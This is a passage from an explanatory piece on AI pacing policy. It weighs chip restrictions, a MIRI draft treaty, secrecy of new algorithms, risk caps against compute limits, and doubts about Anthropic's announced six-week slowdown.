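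One contributor to the scenario would rather restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms keep improving more slowly. In the online discussion that the AI Futures Project started about the plan, they estimated that heavy chip restrictions alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. There would also be less hardware to misuse if the agreement collapsed. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that chips are a promising place to apply pressure because AI needs so many of them and they come from a very specific supply chain.

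The draft treaty described earlier, which would cap training and track AI chips, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as extremely dangerous. The AI Futures Project includes it as "Plan S", an alternative meant to gain more than 25 years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute, have called for a ban with no time limit, though Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

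It is less clear what people would do with so much time. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan wanted to use it to raise human intelligence, so that smarter people could decide what to do about AI. One of the scenario's writers replied that raising the whole population's intelligence would be almost impossible within 30 years and might not make people more careful. Someone who thinks alignment needs about ten more years of research should therefore prefer the shorter plan, since the other 15 years would mean lost lives and missed opportunities without making AI much safer. There is more reason to want the longer plan if researchers are nowhere near a solution.

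An efficient new algorithm could undermine any of these plans. Another commenter argued that if somebody published a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, counting chips in large data centres would no longer stop people from building it. The commenter wanted to stop researchers from sharing new ideas and to limit advanced work to people with security clearances, with American and Chinese officials stationed in each other's laboratories. Defenders of *AI 2040* replied that the plan already includes major efforts to slow the development of new algorithms. One of them thinks such an algorithm is unlikely, because about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power.

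### Who would control the pace?

Another problem with keeping new algorithms secret is that if only the American and Chinese governments knew how to build a superintelligence cheaply, each could build one in secret, and neither could be sure that the other hadn't. Nobody outside the two governments could examine the technology, either. Publishing the research avoids these problems, but it helps anyone who wants to break the agreement. The AI Futures Project prefers to publish, partly because it thinks secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

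A single government could abuse its control over the pace too. The AI Futures Project thinks the best rule in principle would be the cap on each company's risk described earlier, set for example at a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. Companies would then have a reason to adopt safer methods as well as to slow down. But someone has to estimate the risk, and a hostile official could pressure the assessors to punish a company the government disliked. The bias would be hard to prove. A limit on computing power treats all companies alike and is much easier to check.

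The rule that would slow AI at the best time is therefore also the easiest to abuse. The project's members disagree with Amodei about whether timing or preventing abuse matters more at present. Amodei favours blocking models that become dangerously capable without matching improvements in safety, while Lifland prefers limits on computing power. Lifland seems right for the next year or two, because nobody can yet estimate these risks well enough to defend a decision to block a model if a company disputes it.

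Leicht complains, more practically, that nobody agrees on what slowing AI would involve. Supporters can therefore promise benefits that no actual rule would bring, and opponents can attack rules nobody has proposed. He expects governments to try to slow AI anyway as it gets more capable, and fears they will adopt a badly designed policy if nobody has prepared a better one.

Other critics distrust the companies. Some readers of Amodei's essay suspected "safety-washing". One asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent those six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from improving its models to making them safer, which would be a significant sacrifice if true. A third thought employees would expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't currently settle this. A verified report of how Anthropic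 used its chips from November to January would show whether it had moved computing power to safety and customers or continued the same research under another name.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises an objection that would apply even if Anthropic were completely sincere. Anthropic tries to lead the industry so that other companies will copy its safety practices, but staying in front also pushes its rivals to go faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that Anthropic could still influence other companies from second place, though less strongly. If its influence from second place would be nearly as strong, Anthropic could slow down by much more than six weeks and keep most of the influence it says it wants the lead for.
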